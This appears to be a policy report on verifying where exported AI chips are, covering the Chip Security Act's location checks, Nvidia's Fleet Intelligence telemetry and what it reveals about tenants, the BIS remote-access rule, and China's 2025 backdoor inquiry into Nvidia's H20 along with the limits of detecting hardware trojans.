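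Precise coordinates would be even more sensitive, because they could help someone plan a burglary or an attack. Pings can't supply them, although a network address often identifies the building. Satellite positioning could, but it would need a receiver and an antenna with a view of the sky, which data-centre GPUs don't normally have. The amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware.

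The least intrusive way to satisfy the Act is a signed statement that a chip is outside every forbidden country. The landmark server could determine this from the times, send Commerce only the chip's identity and a yes or no, and then delete the times and addresses. The amendment permits this but doesn't require it, and doesn't specify who would run the servers. Nvidia already knows many of the buyers, but running the servers would give it a continuous view of how their businesses were doing. If Commerce ran them, it would gain a direct view of foreign companies' hardware. An independent firm might have less reason to misuse the data, but would give intruders one more place to find it.

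A yes-or-no answer about a chip's location reveals more to Commerce than to someone who hasn't seen the licence application, which names the place where the chip is supposed to be. Commerce can usually infer from "not in China" that the chip is still in the approved building. Limiting the answer to yes or no mainly keeps Commerce from learning when each chip is running and where else it may legitimately have gone. That benefit would disappear if Commerce also used its power to record the location of every chip.

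### Inspections and signed declarations

Inspections need no path into or out of the machine, so they create no new opening for an intruder. They also work for chips that are offline. But an inspector walking through a data centre can see the number of racks, the cooling, the network layout and possibly the names of tenants. A ping reveals none of these, so an operator with military customers might prefer it.

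Rehman mainly objects that the Act calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be surprise visits. An operator that knew the date could bring in the missing chips, or something resembling them. The alleged scheme with the dummy servers suggests this worry is realistic. The word "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, so Commerce could write regulations that allow them. The inspector could also send each GPU a nonce on the spot and check the signature it returns. A dummy server couldn't produce a valid signature, because swapping a label doesn't change the key inside the chip.

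Declarations reveal the least, because a company only states that it can account for all its chips, and nobody outside has to see its machines or network addresses. (The amendment calls these statements "attestations", though people sign them rather than chips.) To qualify, an American company must show that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A company that signed a false declaration would risk penalties under export law. However, Commerce would be relying on the company's word, as AI regulators mostly do already, and a declaration is only as accurate as the company's own stocktaking.

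The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the act would cost the government only $12 million from 2026 to 2031, enough for about ten additional officials at $240,000 a year each. They would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate includes no money for inspectors to visit data centres around the world, so exporters and operators would presumably have to pay for those visits.

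There is no comparable figure for the companies' costs. The budget office left out the cost of the mechanisms because the mechanisms would be conditions of an export licence, and no company has a right to a licence. It counted only what companies that don't need a licence would spend on supplying information to Commerce, and expected this to be below $214 million a year. That number is a legal threshold, so the actual cost could be far smaller. The amendment directs Commerce to study the cost of the mechanisms before it chooses any.

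Developing secure firmware for pings is expensive, but each additional ping costs almost nothing. The cost of inspections depends mostly on the number of sites and how hard they are to reach. Declarations are cheap for a large American cloud company that already tracks its equipment. An operator in Malaysia with similar records would first have to persuade Commerce that it was reliable, so the Act could give American cloud companies an advantage over foreign competitors.

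### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already had much of it built in. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. (He was then planning a bill of his own that would also have kept unlicensed chips from starting.)

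In November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked about his account. Foster co-sponsored the Act, so he has an interest in presenting the conversation this way. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to verify the location of their chips with its own tool, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This makes it difficult to argue that chips can't report a location at all.

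The association could still be right to use the word "untested". A tool that works for customers who want it to work may fail against an operator trying to deceive it, and neither side has published a trial against such an operator. The amendment partly allows for this problem, since it requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the Act becomes law and requires Commerce to estimate the cost of defeating them on a large scale.

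### The dispute over security

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that even if tracking works, a flaw in the mechanism could expose the location of chips in American military and government systems, because chip makers sell the same products at home and abroad. Worse, an attacker might use the mechanism to disrupt or disable the chips.

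The June wording of the House amendment addresses part of this concern. It leaves out the clause the Center pointed to in the Senate bill, which required officials to study ways of altering the functions of illicitly acquired chips. It also doesn't direct Commerce to apply its rules to chips in the United States. But Nvidia would probably rather install the same firmware everywhere than maintain two versions, so an American hospital could still have the location code in its GPUs without any law requiring it.

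The danger from the code would depend on what it can do. A chip that only signs nonces doesn't store its own location, so breaking into it wouldn't reveal a list of sites. Whoever ran the landmark servers, or Commerce, would hold that list. The signing code would still accept messages from outside, and a bug in it could let an intruder into other parts of the machine. That risk is smaller when the code is short, open to inspection and unable to change anything else on the chip. The amendment doesn't require the code to have these properties or require anyone to publish the protocol.

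For these reasons, the Center's warning about disabled chips seems right about a mechanism with control functions but overstated for a simple ping. However, a firmware update could add control functions to a mechanism that only answers pings. Commerce has to review the mechanisms within two years and then every year for three years, and it may require improvements.

### Trade, and who stands to gain

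The sponsors say that better security would allow more exports. The original bill referred to "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries, and the amendment calls for Commerce to recommend looser controls for chips that include the mechanisms. Because it calls only for recommendations, an operator that installed the location checks would have no guarantee of getting more chips. The budget office expects Commerce to refuse more licences under the Act. Exports and refusals could both rise if trusted buyers found it easier to get chips and others found it harder.

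Representative John Moolenaar, another sponsor, says in Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* that the Act would protect American jobs and industry. The industry's association evidently disagreed. Its members would have to pay to build the mechanisms, and they could lose foreign customers who don't want an American agency checking on their hardware. Beijing has already raised this objection about Nvidia's chips.

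The amendment lets Commerce waive the requirements if they place an "undue burden" on American competitiveness and conflict with national security interests, and if the department's existing powers can't deal adequately with competition from foreign chips. Commerce must give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis with figures. Chip makers would have a strong incentive to help write that analysis.

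Nvidia has competing interests in location checks. The Standard notes that it could face new compliance costs, and Eastland reports that it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to China and the surrounding region in the three months to October 2026. But it also needs Congress to believe it can control where its best chips go. If Commerce accepts Nvidia's tracking tool, the company will be supplying the evidence about its own exports.

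## Nvidia Fleet Intelligence and telemetry

Nvidia designed its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help data centres maintain their GPUs. The tool collects *telemetry*, measurements such as power, temperature and utilisation that a machine sends to a monitoring service. In a fleet of 10,000 GPUs, some will always be overheating or failing, and operators lose less working time if they find these early. Nvidia now also wants to use the tool to help show the US government that exported chips are where they should be. Checking location requires far less telemetry than maintenance does, and the extra telemetry can reveal a lot about tenants' work.

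### From an optional service to a requirement

In December 2025 Nvidia announced an "opt-in, customer-installed service" and described the data as "customer managed". It said its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. By May 2026 the service was free and generally available to the owners, operators and tenants of data-centre GPUs. Nvidia named the cloud companies Lambda and IREN among those that had tried it early.

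On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require *neoclouds* outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes Nvidia's press release as saying customers can use the tool to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions from House committees about whether the company's chips had reached China illegally.

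Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) rightly notes that this figure doesn't show how well the tool catches diversion. Nvidia disclosed neither a start date for the requirement nor any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia could presumably stop selling GPUs to a neocloud that refused, and a company that only rents out GPUs would struggle to survive that.

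The December 2025 denial may still be literally true, because Fleet Intelligence is software on the server, not a circuit in the GPU. But a buyer who objects to tracking probably won't care whether software or hardware does it.

### The path of the data

A reading from a GPU reaches an auditor like this:

1. The operator installs a small program, the *agent*, on each server. It reads figures from Nvidia's driver and management software, and Nvidia (2026) says it uses less than 1% of the processor's time.
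2. The agent saves the figures in a local database and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.
3. On newer GPUs, the agent also collects signed measurements of the firmware, once a day or on request. Nvidia's attestation service checks them and returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence.
4. The operator sees the whole fleet on a dashboard, grouped by site, with any faults marked.
5. The operator can ask for an inventory report as a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature. Nvidia added this in version 1.5, according to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*.

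Nvidia has published the agent's source code. The company says the agent only reads data and can't change server or GPU settings. Operators can inspect the code, or have the agent write its output to a local file before sending anything. Outsiders can therefore check what leaves the server, which is more than they could do with the Clipper chip, but they can't check what Nvidia's cloud service does with the data.

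The published code also makes it easier for a dishonest operator to write a version that sends false figures. Nvidia's signature on the inventory report doesn't show that the entries are true, because they came from a program on a computer that the operator controls. If the GPU itself signed nothing, Nvidia could sign a list of invented serial numbers.

Software bugs can also make an inventory inaccurate. Until version 1.3, the agent reported duplicate serial numbers for some of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, so an auditor who counted distinct numbers would have thought chips were missing. Until version 1.4, one unreadable GPU could stop the agent from reporting any of the GPUs in that server. Nvidia fixed both bugs, but such errors matter more in a tool for export audits than in one for maintenance.

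### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data and gives a reason for each item. Forty-five items describe the machine, and the agent sends them once or when they change. It also sends more than 50 measurements repeatedly. The table covers the items most relevant to this report. Its last column is this report's assessment of the data somebody would need to establish which chip is where, and Nvidia doesn't sort the data this way.

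| Item | Nvidia's reason for collecting it | Does a location audit need it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU serial number | Warranties, returns and inventory | Yes |
| GPU product name | Expected performance and planning | Yes, because the rules depend on the model |
| Public internet address | Tracing outside access, and auditing | It helps, but an operator can disguise it |
| GPU firmware version | Finding known flaws and needed updates | Only to check an attestation |
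| Name of the server | Finding it in logs and dashboards | No |
| Time of the last restart | Spotting frequent restarts | No |
| Disk space in use | Preventing outages and understanding the workload | No |
| Power draw | A single reading for policy and billing | No |
| Total energy used | Energy accounts, including which tenants use the most | No |
| GPU memory in use | Deciding when to add capacity or move work | No |
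| Activity of the tensor cores | Analysing deep-learning programs | No |
| Traffic between GPUs | Finding imbalances and bottlenecks | No |
| Use of the video encoder | Planning for video and streaming | No |

An audit needs perhaps four of the 45 descriptive items and none of the repeated measurements. The rest are useful for maintenance. Lambda's chief scientist, for instance, told Nvidia that the alerts caught both failures and early signs of them. But unless Nvidia offers a smaller version, an operator who joins for an audit will send all of this data.

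### How it knows where a GPU is

None of the 45 items is a location. The release notes mention a location for each machine and each *compute zone*, a group of servers at one physical or cloud site, but do not explain how Nvidia determines it. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has not described the method it will use in audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the system uses server telemetry and communication delay, which would make it similar to the ping in the Chip Security Act. Nvidia's technical documentation does not confirm this.

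The reliability of a location result depends on which of these signals Nvidia uses. A public internet address usually indicates the country, but the operator can route traffic through another country. The agent has assigned servers to compute zones since version 1.4.1, but it runs on a computer the operator controls. Timing is better evidence if the GPU signs the reply. If the service only times a reply from the agent, it measures the distance to the agent, which a smuggler could run in Malaysia while the GPUs were in Shenzhen.

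Attestation would close part of this gap, but Nvidia supports it in Fleet Intelligence only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, its two newest generations. The tool also monitors the older Hopper, Ampere and Ada Lovelace chips, which include the H100 and A100. For these, Nvidia has only the agent's report to identify each GPU. Even for a Blackwell chip, passing attestation doesn't show that the GPU is at the address listed in the inventory.

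Nvidia plans to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the products are still there. An inspector who can read serial numbers off the racks doesn't have to trust the software agent, so for older chips these visits may be more useful than the software.

#### In confidential-computing mode

The attestation in Fleet Intelligence comes from Nvidia's confidential-computing technology, so a GPU that hides a tenant's work should still be able to identify itself. Activity readings are harder to get because the agent collects them through the driver, which in confidential-computing mode runs inside the tenant's protected virtual machine. The agent would have to run there too, with the tenant's cooperation.

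Fleet Intelligence might not be able to collect all its measurements from a GPU in confidential mode, because several of them come from the GPU's profiling counters and that mode restricts profiling. A second collector works "out of band", which normally means through a separate maintenance processor in the server, and could presumably still report hardware faults. A tenant who relies on confidential mode for privacy would want a list of the readings that remain available, but Nvidia has not published one.

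### What the readings reveal about a tenant

Nvidia's reasons for collecting the activity readings also show how to guess what a GPU is doing. *Tensor cores* are circuits that do the large multiplications in machine learning, and the agent reports separately on the types of number they handle. Heavy work with 16-bit numbers suggests AI training or *inference* (running a finished model). Integer work suggests inference with a model that stores rounded numbers to save memory. Double-precision work is typical of scientific simulation, and a busy video encoder suggests streaming.

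Patterns in telemetry over time reveal more about the work. Training keeps a large group of GPUs busy together for days, with a lot of traffic between them. A chatbot's load usually rises in the morning and falls at night, and the hour at which it rises suggests where its users live. A sudden stop after three weeks of steady work may mean that a model is finished or that a training run has failed, and either would be useful for a competitor to know.

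The readings also allow a rough estimate of the size of a training run:

operations ≈ number of GPUs × peak operations per second × share of time busy × seconds

Suppose a tenant rents 1,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak, and keeps their tensor cores busy 40% of the time for 30 days. That comes to about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because busy circuits don't always work at full speed, but a rival could still use it to judge roughly how ambitious a model the tenant was training.

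The classifiers that Ansari described can do this sorting automatically, but even with the 95% accuracy they reach in cooperative settings, many of their alarms will be false when training is rare. If 50 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it will flag about 48 of the training runs and about 48 of the other 950 jobs, so half of its alarms will be false. An official could use it to decide whom to question, but shouldn't penalise anyone on its result alone.

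A tenant with something to hide could make the figures less reliable by running pointless calculations in quiet periods or slowing down training, though both waste expensive GPU time. Ordinary tenants have no reason to pay for this, so this kind of telemetry reveals the most about people who have done nothing wrong.

#### What the readings don't contain

No item on Nvidia's list contains prompts, model outputs or model weights. The agent counts the bytes that pass between GPUs but does not copy them. Researchers have extracted secrets from computers by measuring their power use, but such attacks generally need very rapid and precise readings, while a monitoring service collects only occasional averages. Fleet Intelligence should therefore not expose a hospital's patient records, but it could show that the hospital uses AI mainly on weekdays.

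Text fields are a less obvious risk. An engineer might well name a server after the customer who rents it. When a GPU fails, Fleet Intelligence also analyses raw error messages from the server's operating system, and on Linux these often include the name of the program that was running. An operator can reduce the risk by using meaningless names, but it has to choose them before it installs the agent.

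### Who agrees, and to what

The operator decides whether to install the agent, but a foreign neocloud that declines may now be unable to get GPUs. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that if promising to use the tool would help get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it". He also worried that the new export rules might vilify a whole region, since his honest customers had already passed background checks.

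Tenants have less say. If the operator manages the operating system, it can install the agent without asking them. If the tenant controls the whole machine, the operator needs the tenant's help to install the agent, but can make that help a condition of the rental. Tenants can also sign up for Fleet Intelligence themselves, and the service has separate views for cloud providers and tenants. This lets them see some of the data, but they cannot veto what the operator sends. A tenant's own customers have probably never heard of the tool.

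Since version 1.6, customers have been able to download all their Fleet Intelligence data with an access key, so an intruder might not need to break into Nvidia to get that data. Nvidia lets customers limit what a key can do, and it has added a firewall and a cap on the rate of requests. But someone who stole a key with full access could presumably collect the same inventory and readings as the operator, for every site in the fleet.

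#### How long the data lasts

Nvidia gives a reason for collecting each item of telemetry but no retention period, and its product terms set no deadline for deletion. A comment in the agent's code says the telemetry is sent for "centralized monitoring and long-term storage". Operators can have Fleet Intelligence automatically remove machines that have been offline for some time, but those machines still appear in inventory reports. An auditor would want those records to investigate missing chips.

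Nvidia also plans to use some of the data to predict failures, by gathering what it calls anonymous signals about faults from all its customers. This could benefit everyone who owns a GPU, but it means that "customer managed" doesn't cover every use of the data. Nvidia hasn't explained what it removes to make the signals anonymous.

#### When a government asks

Nvidia's terms can't override a valid legal demand. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require companies to produce records about controlled exports, and its regulations generally make them keep such records for five years. A temperature reading from a data centre wouldn't normally count as an export record, but it might start to resemble one if an operator used the same data stream to pass an audit.

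The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires American communications and cloud providers to hand over data they control when they receive a valid order, even if the data is stored abroad. If Fleet Intelligence counts as such a service, a Malaysian operator couldn't protect its telemetry by having Nvidia store it in Malaysia, and its best protection would be for Nvidia never to have the data.

### When the customer matters as well as the place

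A location check can't detect a Chinese company renting American chips in a data centre abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this practice in a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to export advanced AI chips if it knows they are going to a data centre, in any country, that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a score in the export rules based on a chip's speed and the size of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch estimate that this is about 750 H100s. Fleet Intelligence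 has no attestation for those chips.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count together if they share resources over a network, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work between them. The duty also continues after delivery, so an operator that signs up a large Chinese customer next year will need a licence for chips it already has. Operators that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

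#### Questions about customers

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS now expects suppliers to ask foreign data centres how they check their customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls those customers, and to keep records of the answers. If a data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier has to treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. An operator that stayed silent because it had promised its tenants confidentiality would therefore raise the same warning sign as one that was hiding something.

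The operator may have to ask about more than the tenant. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also applies when someone uses remote access to train or supply a model for a restricted company. Suppose a German software firm rents 1,000 H100s to build a model for a Chinese carmaker. The firm's ownership would raise no concern, so the operator would discover the problem only by asking what the model was for and who had ordered it.

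An exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, also depends on tenants using the computing power exclusively for that purpose. Anyone relying on it must file a notice with BIS. Officials who doubted the notice might be tempted to look at activity readings. These could show that the work didn't look like a recommender system, but not who would benefit from it.

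The data listed for Fleet Intelligence doesn't include who owns a tenant, so it can't be used to answer the main question under the new rule. But it could become more sensitive if combined with answers to that question. Someone who knew which customers rented which machines could use telemetry on what those machines were doing to follow named companies' AI projects from week to week.

#### A disputed rule

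Lawyers question whether BIS has the authority to issue the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it wasn't sure it already had that power. Nvidia has asked Congress to put that authority into law.

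BIS now argues that supplying computing power to Chinese companies from abroad has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If that view prevails, records that an operator made for billing or maintenance could become evidence about rentals it thought were legal. Privacy advocates worry about this kind of later use, which here would require only a new reading of an existing rule. A court might instead strike the rule down, but suppliers would still have the customer information they had collected under it.

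### The least that an audit needs

An audit under these rules has to answer two questions: is each chip at its licensed site, and does any restricted company have access to too much computing power there? For the first, an operator could provide a short record for each GPU:

- its identity, signed by the GPU if it is able to
- its model
- whether it is at the licensed site, yes or no
- the date of the check

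The check could happen at a random time each month, so that a smuggler couldn't bring a GPU back for it. The older chips can't attest in Fleet Intelligence, so an inspector would have to visit a sample of sites to check them.

The second answer should come from contracts, because the threshold concerns the computing power available to a customer, whether or not the customer uses it. The operator could keep a list of its large customers, their ultimate parent companies and the capacity each one rents, and show it to an auditor without sending it to Nvidia. Small tenants could stay off the list unless they shared an owner and together exceeded the threshold. The operator would also need a signed statement from each large customer saying whom it builds models for. A customer could lie in that statement, but GPU telemetry would not reveal the lie either.

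The Commerce Department has already accepted something similar. American-owned companies can receive advanced chips without a licence in Malaysia and the four other countries that Commerce considers risky, provided that the exporter files a monthly report, which doesn't require telemetry. According to National Law Review, the report covers the companies involved and their parents, the destination and any other end users, the product and its classification, its performance score, the quantity and the date.

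For 1,000 GPUs, the short record would have 4,000 entries a month. If the agent took 50 readings from each GPU every minute, it would produce about 2.2 billion readings a month.

Collecting the full stream could make cheating harder, because an operator using dummy servers would have to invent realistic power and temperature readings for every missing GPU. This is a reasonable but weak argument for collecting it from chips without attestation, since the operator could record a month of genuine readings and resend them with new dates. For Blackwell and later chips, a fresh signature is better evidence than any amount of temperature data.

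Much of the software for a smaller record already exists. The agent can write to a local file instead of Nvidia's cloud, and its code includes controls for choosing which components run. Nvidia could offer foreign neoclouds an audit mode that sends only the smaller record, and keep the maintenance service optional, as it was in December 2025.

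## China's inquiry into the H20 and proof that no backdoor exists

A foreign buyer may want evidence from Nvidia that a chip contains no hidden way to track it or switch it off. In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), demanded such evidence for the H20. Nvidia designed the H20, a slower relative of the H100, to stay within American export limits.

### The summons

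On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20s it sold in China and to hand over supporting documents. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published a translation of the CAC's statement in *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The CAC claimed that serious security problems had been found in Nvidia's chips. It said that US lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

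The statement identified no circuit, firmware version or test result, and heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* noted that the CAC didn't name its experts. The lawmakers it cited did have a bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, and a week before the statement the White House had published a plan to explore location checks. But a proposal for future chips isn't evidence about chips already on sale. The remark about mature technology adds little evidence, because Nvidia could know how to build a remote shutdown without having built one.

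The CAC relied on laws that let officials summon a company when they find a significant security risk. A summons isn't a penalty, and Geopolitechs thought any fine on the company was unlikely to exceed 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious for Nvidia. In 2023 the CAC reviewed Micron, an American memory chip maker, for seven weeks and failed it. Some Chinese companies that run critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's chips from their supply chains.

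Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely, as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. In its longer denial, which also mentioned the Clipper chip, Nvidia recommended "independent validation" as part of good security but didn't cite an independent examination of the H20, so the public had only unsupported statements from both sides.

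### Security and trade

News outlets around the world then reported that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, had attacked Nvidia in a commentary. China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press, found that the newspaper had never printed it. One of the newspaper's younger commentators had posted it on the messaging app WeChat, in a chatty style meant to spread. The commentator asked Nvidia for "convincing security proofs", according to Arab News' *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. Another WeChat account, with ties to the state broadcaster, claimed that Nvidia could shut its chips down through a hardware backdoor. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media* (2025) adds that this account made complaints unrelated to backdoors, calling the H20 outdated and bad for the environment.

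Security probably wasn't the only motive. On 15 July Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on television that America was selling China its "fourth best" chip and wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, Tom's Hardware reported. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* relays a Financial Times report that three Chinese agencies, including the CAC, found such remarks insulting and pushed harder for Chinese chips. Within a week the CAC had told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering H20s, on security grounds, according to Notebookcheck. The state planning agency, which has long wanted China to make its own chips, then asked companies to stop buying from Nvidia altogether.

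On the other hand, sources told Bloomberg that officials warned most strongly against using the chips for government and national-security work (*China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot*, 2025), which is where a government afraid of backdoors would be strictest. The two motives also overlap, because a country that fears a foreign supplier could switch off its computers has a security reason to make its own chips.

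China's next steps look more like trade policy. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the CAC told companies to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, a different Nvidia chip. By November the government had directed new state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*. In January 2026, just as Washington cleared the faster H200 for export, customs officials told their agents that it could not enter the country, but gave no reason. The Business Times' *China's customs agents are told Nvidia's H200 chips not permitted* discussed protecting Chinese chip makers and bargaining as possible motives.

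The ban softened in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, which each had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. The H200 and the H20 belong to the same generation, so a regulator who believed that one had a remote shutdown should have suspected the other. Keeping most of the chips abroad leaves more of the home market to Chinese chip makers but does little for security, since a backdoor could expose a Chinese company's data in Malaysia as easily as in Shanghai.

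Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that by November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, and Nvidia had stopped shipping them without saying why. Some Chinese buyers seem less worried than their government. In October, a university with close military ties bought two H200s for its management school for about $61,500 each (*Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, 2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* cites an estimate that smuggled Nvidia chips provide 22% of China's AI computing power.

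Chinese officials probably did worry about backdoors in government systems, and probably also found the worry useful for promoting Chinese chips. If so, proof from Nvidia that the H20 had no backdoor would not have reopened the market by itself. But other buyers could reasonably ask whether the chips they buy have backdoors, so it matters whether anyone could answer them.

### Where a hidden function could enter

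Somebody could add a hidden function at any stage between the designer's computer and the buyer's door.

| Stage | What somebody could add | What an inspection can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A secret command, in every chip | Reviewers with the design code can trace what each command does | A weakness that looks like a mistake |
| Fabrication | Altered transistors or wiring | Microscope images that differ from the design | Very fine changes, and chips outside the sample |
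| Packaging | An extra component, or a copy of the chip's secret key | X-rays can show the component | The copied key, which leaves no trace on the chip |
| Firmware | A remote command in software | Reviewers can read the source code and rebuild the program | Code that arrives in a later update |
| Distribution | A modified circuit board | Differences from boards bought elsewhere | A change to every board, or one inside a sealed part |

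The CAC's accusation concerned Nvidia itself, so the design and firmware matter most. A function that Nvidia had designed in would be the hardest to find by inspecting chips. Every H20 would have it, so comparing two of them would show no difference. Comparing a chip with the design would show none either, because the design would include the function.

Tampering during distribution is also a plausible worry. A document leaked by Edward Snowden described NSA staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers, fitting it with implants and sending it on. The American rules for the H200 may have made Chinese buyers more suspicious. Nvidia's suppliers assemble the chip in Taiwan, but The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) explains that it has to travel to China through the United States so that the US government can collect a 25% tariff. Independent laboratories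 there must also test its performance and security, which Washington regards as a safeguard but Beijing could see as another opportunity for someone to tamper with the chip.

### What a microscope can find

A security team in Bochum, Germany, ran one of the best public tests of imaging, published in 2023 as *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues). One group made 40 small changes to the layout files for four real chips, made on 90- to 28-nanometre processes, so that the files no longer matched the chips. Another group photographed the chips with an electron microscope and searched for the differences.

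They found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. They also had about 500 false alarms among roughly 1.5 million *standard cells*, the small blocks of circuitry from which engineers assemble a chip. That is one for every 3,000 cells. At that rate, a GPU with a billion cells would produce over 300,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to examine each one. Nvidia's chips also have much finer features than any in the study, and the method requires the layout file, which Nvidia has strong commercial reasons to keep secret.

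Some changes don't alter the layout at all. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed how a factory could sabotage a random number generator based on one of Intel's by changing only the traces of impurities that control how a few transistors conduct. The generator would still pass its own self-test and the standard tests for randomness, but an attacker who knew about the change would have to guess only 32 bits of a key instead of 128. Other researchers later found that an electron microscope can reveal such changes, with extra work.

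Imaging a chip this way destroys it, so the buyer can check only a sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips have been altered, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of *n* is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If somebody has altered one chip in every hundred and microscope inspection always detects the alteration, a buyer who inspects a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of finding an altered chip. The inspection would destroy all 300, worth $8.1 million at the H200's reported price of $27,000 each. But an intelligence agency interested in a single laboratory might alter only one chip in 10,000, and the same sample would then have a 3% chance of including one.

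### Why testing can't prove absence

Running the chip and watching what it does is cheaper and leaves it intact. This is good at finding faults that show up in ordinary use, but it is likely to miss a function that stays inactive until the chip receives a signal. Suppose the chip shuts down when it receives a particular 64-bit number. A tester who tried a billion of the 2⁶⁴ possible numbers every second would need up to 585 years to find it. With a 128-bit number, the search would never finish in practice.

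The number that triggers a shutdown could be hidden in an image, a line of text or a file of model weights, so disconnecting the data centre from the internet wouldn't fully protect the buyer. The shutdown could also be set for a date and need no message. A buyer can therefore test a chip for years and learn only that nothing has triggered a shutdown so far.

The CAC's accusations against Nvidia covered both tracking and shutdown, but a careful operator could protect itself only from tracking without Nvidia's help. A GPU can report its location only through its host computer, and the operator can log that computer's traffic or disconnect it. Logging might miss a report hidden in traffic the operator permits, but a disconnected computer can't send one.

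### Reading the source code

Reviewers who can read the design and the firmware can look for the code that checks for the secret number, rather than having to guess the number. Britain tried this with Huawei, a Chinese supplier of telecoms equipment. In 2010 the company set up a centre in Oxfordshire where British staff with security clearances examined the equipment's code, and British officials later oversaw the work. In 2019 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the staff couldn't confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks.

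Engineers use *reproducible builds* to show that a program was compiled from a particular version of its source code. They fix every tool and setting that affects the compiled program, so that anyone who repeats the process gets an identical file. A reviewer in Beijing could build the H20's firmware from source, hash the result, and compare that hash with the one in the GPU's attestation report. The reviewer would still have to trust the hardware that reported the hash and understand the code well enough to notice a weakness disguised as a bug.

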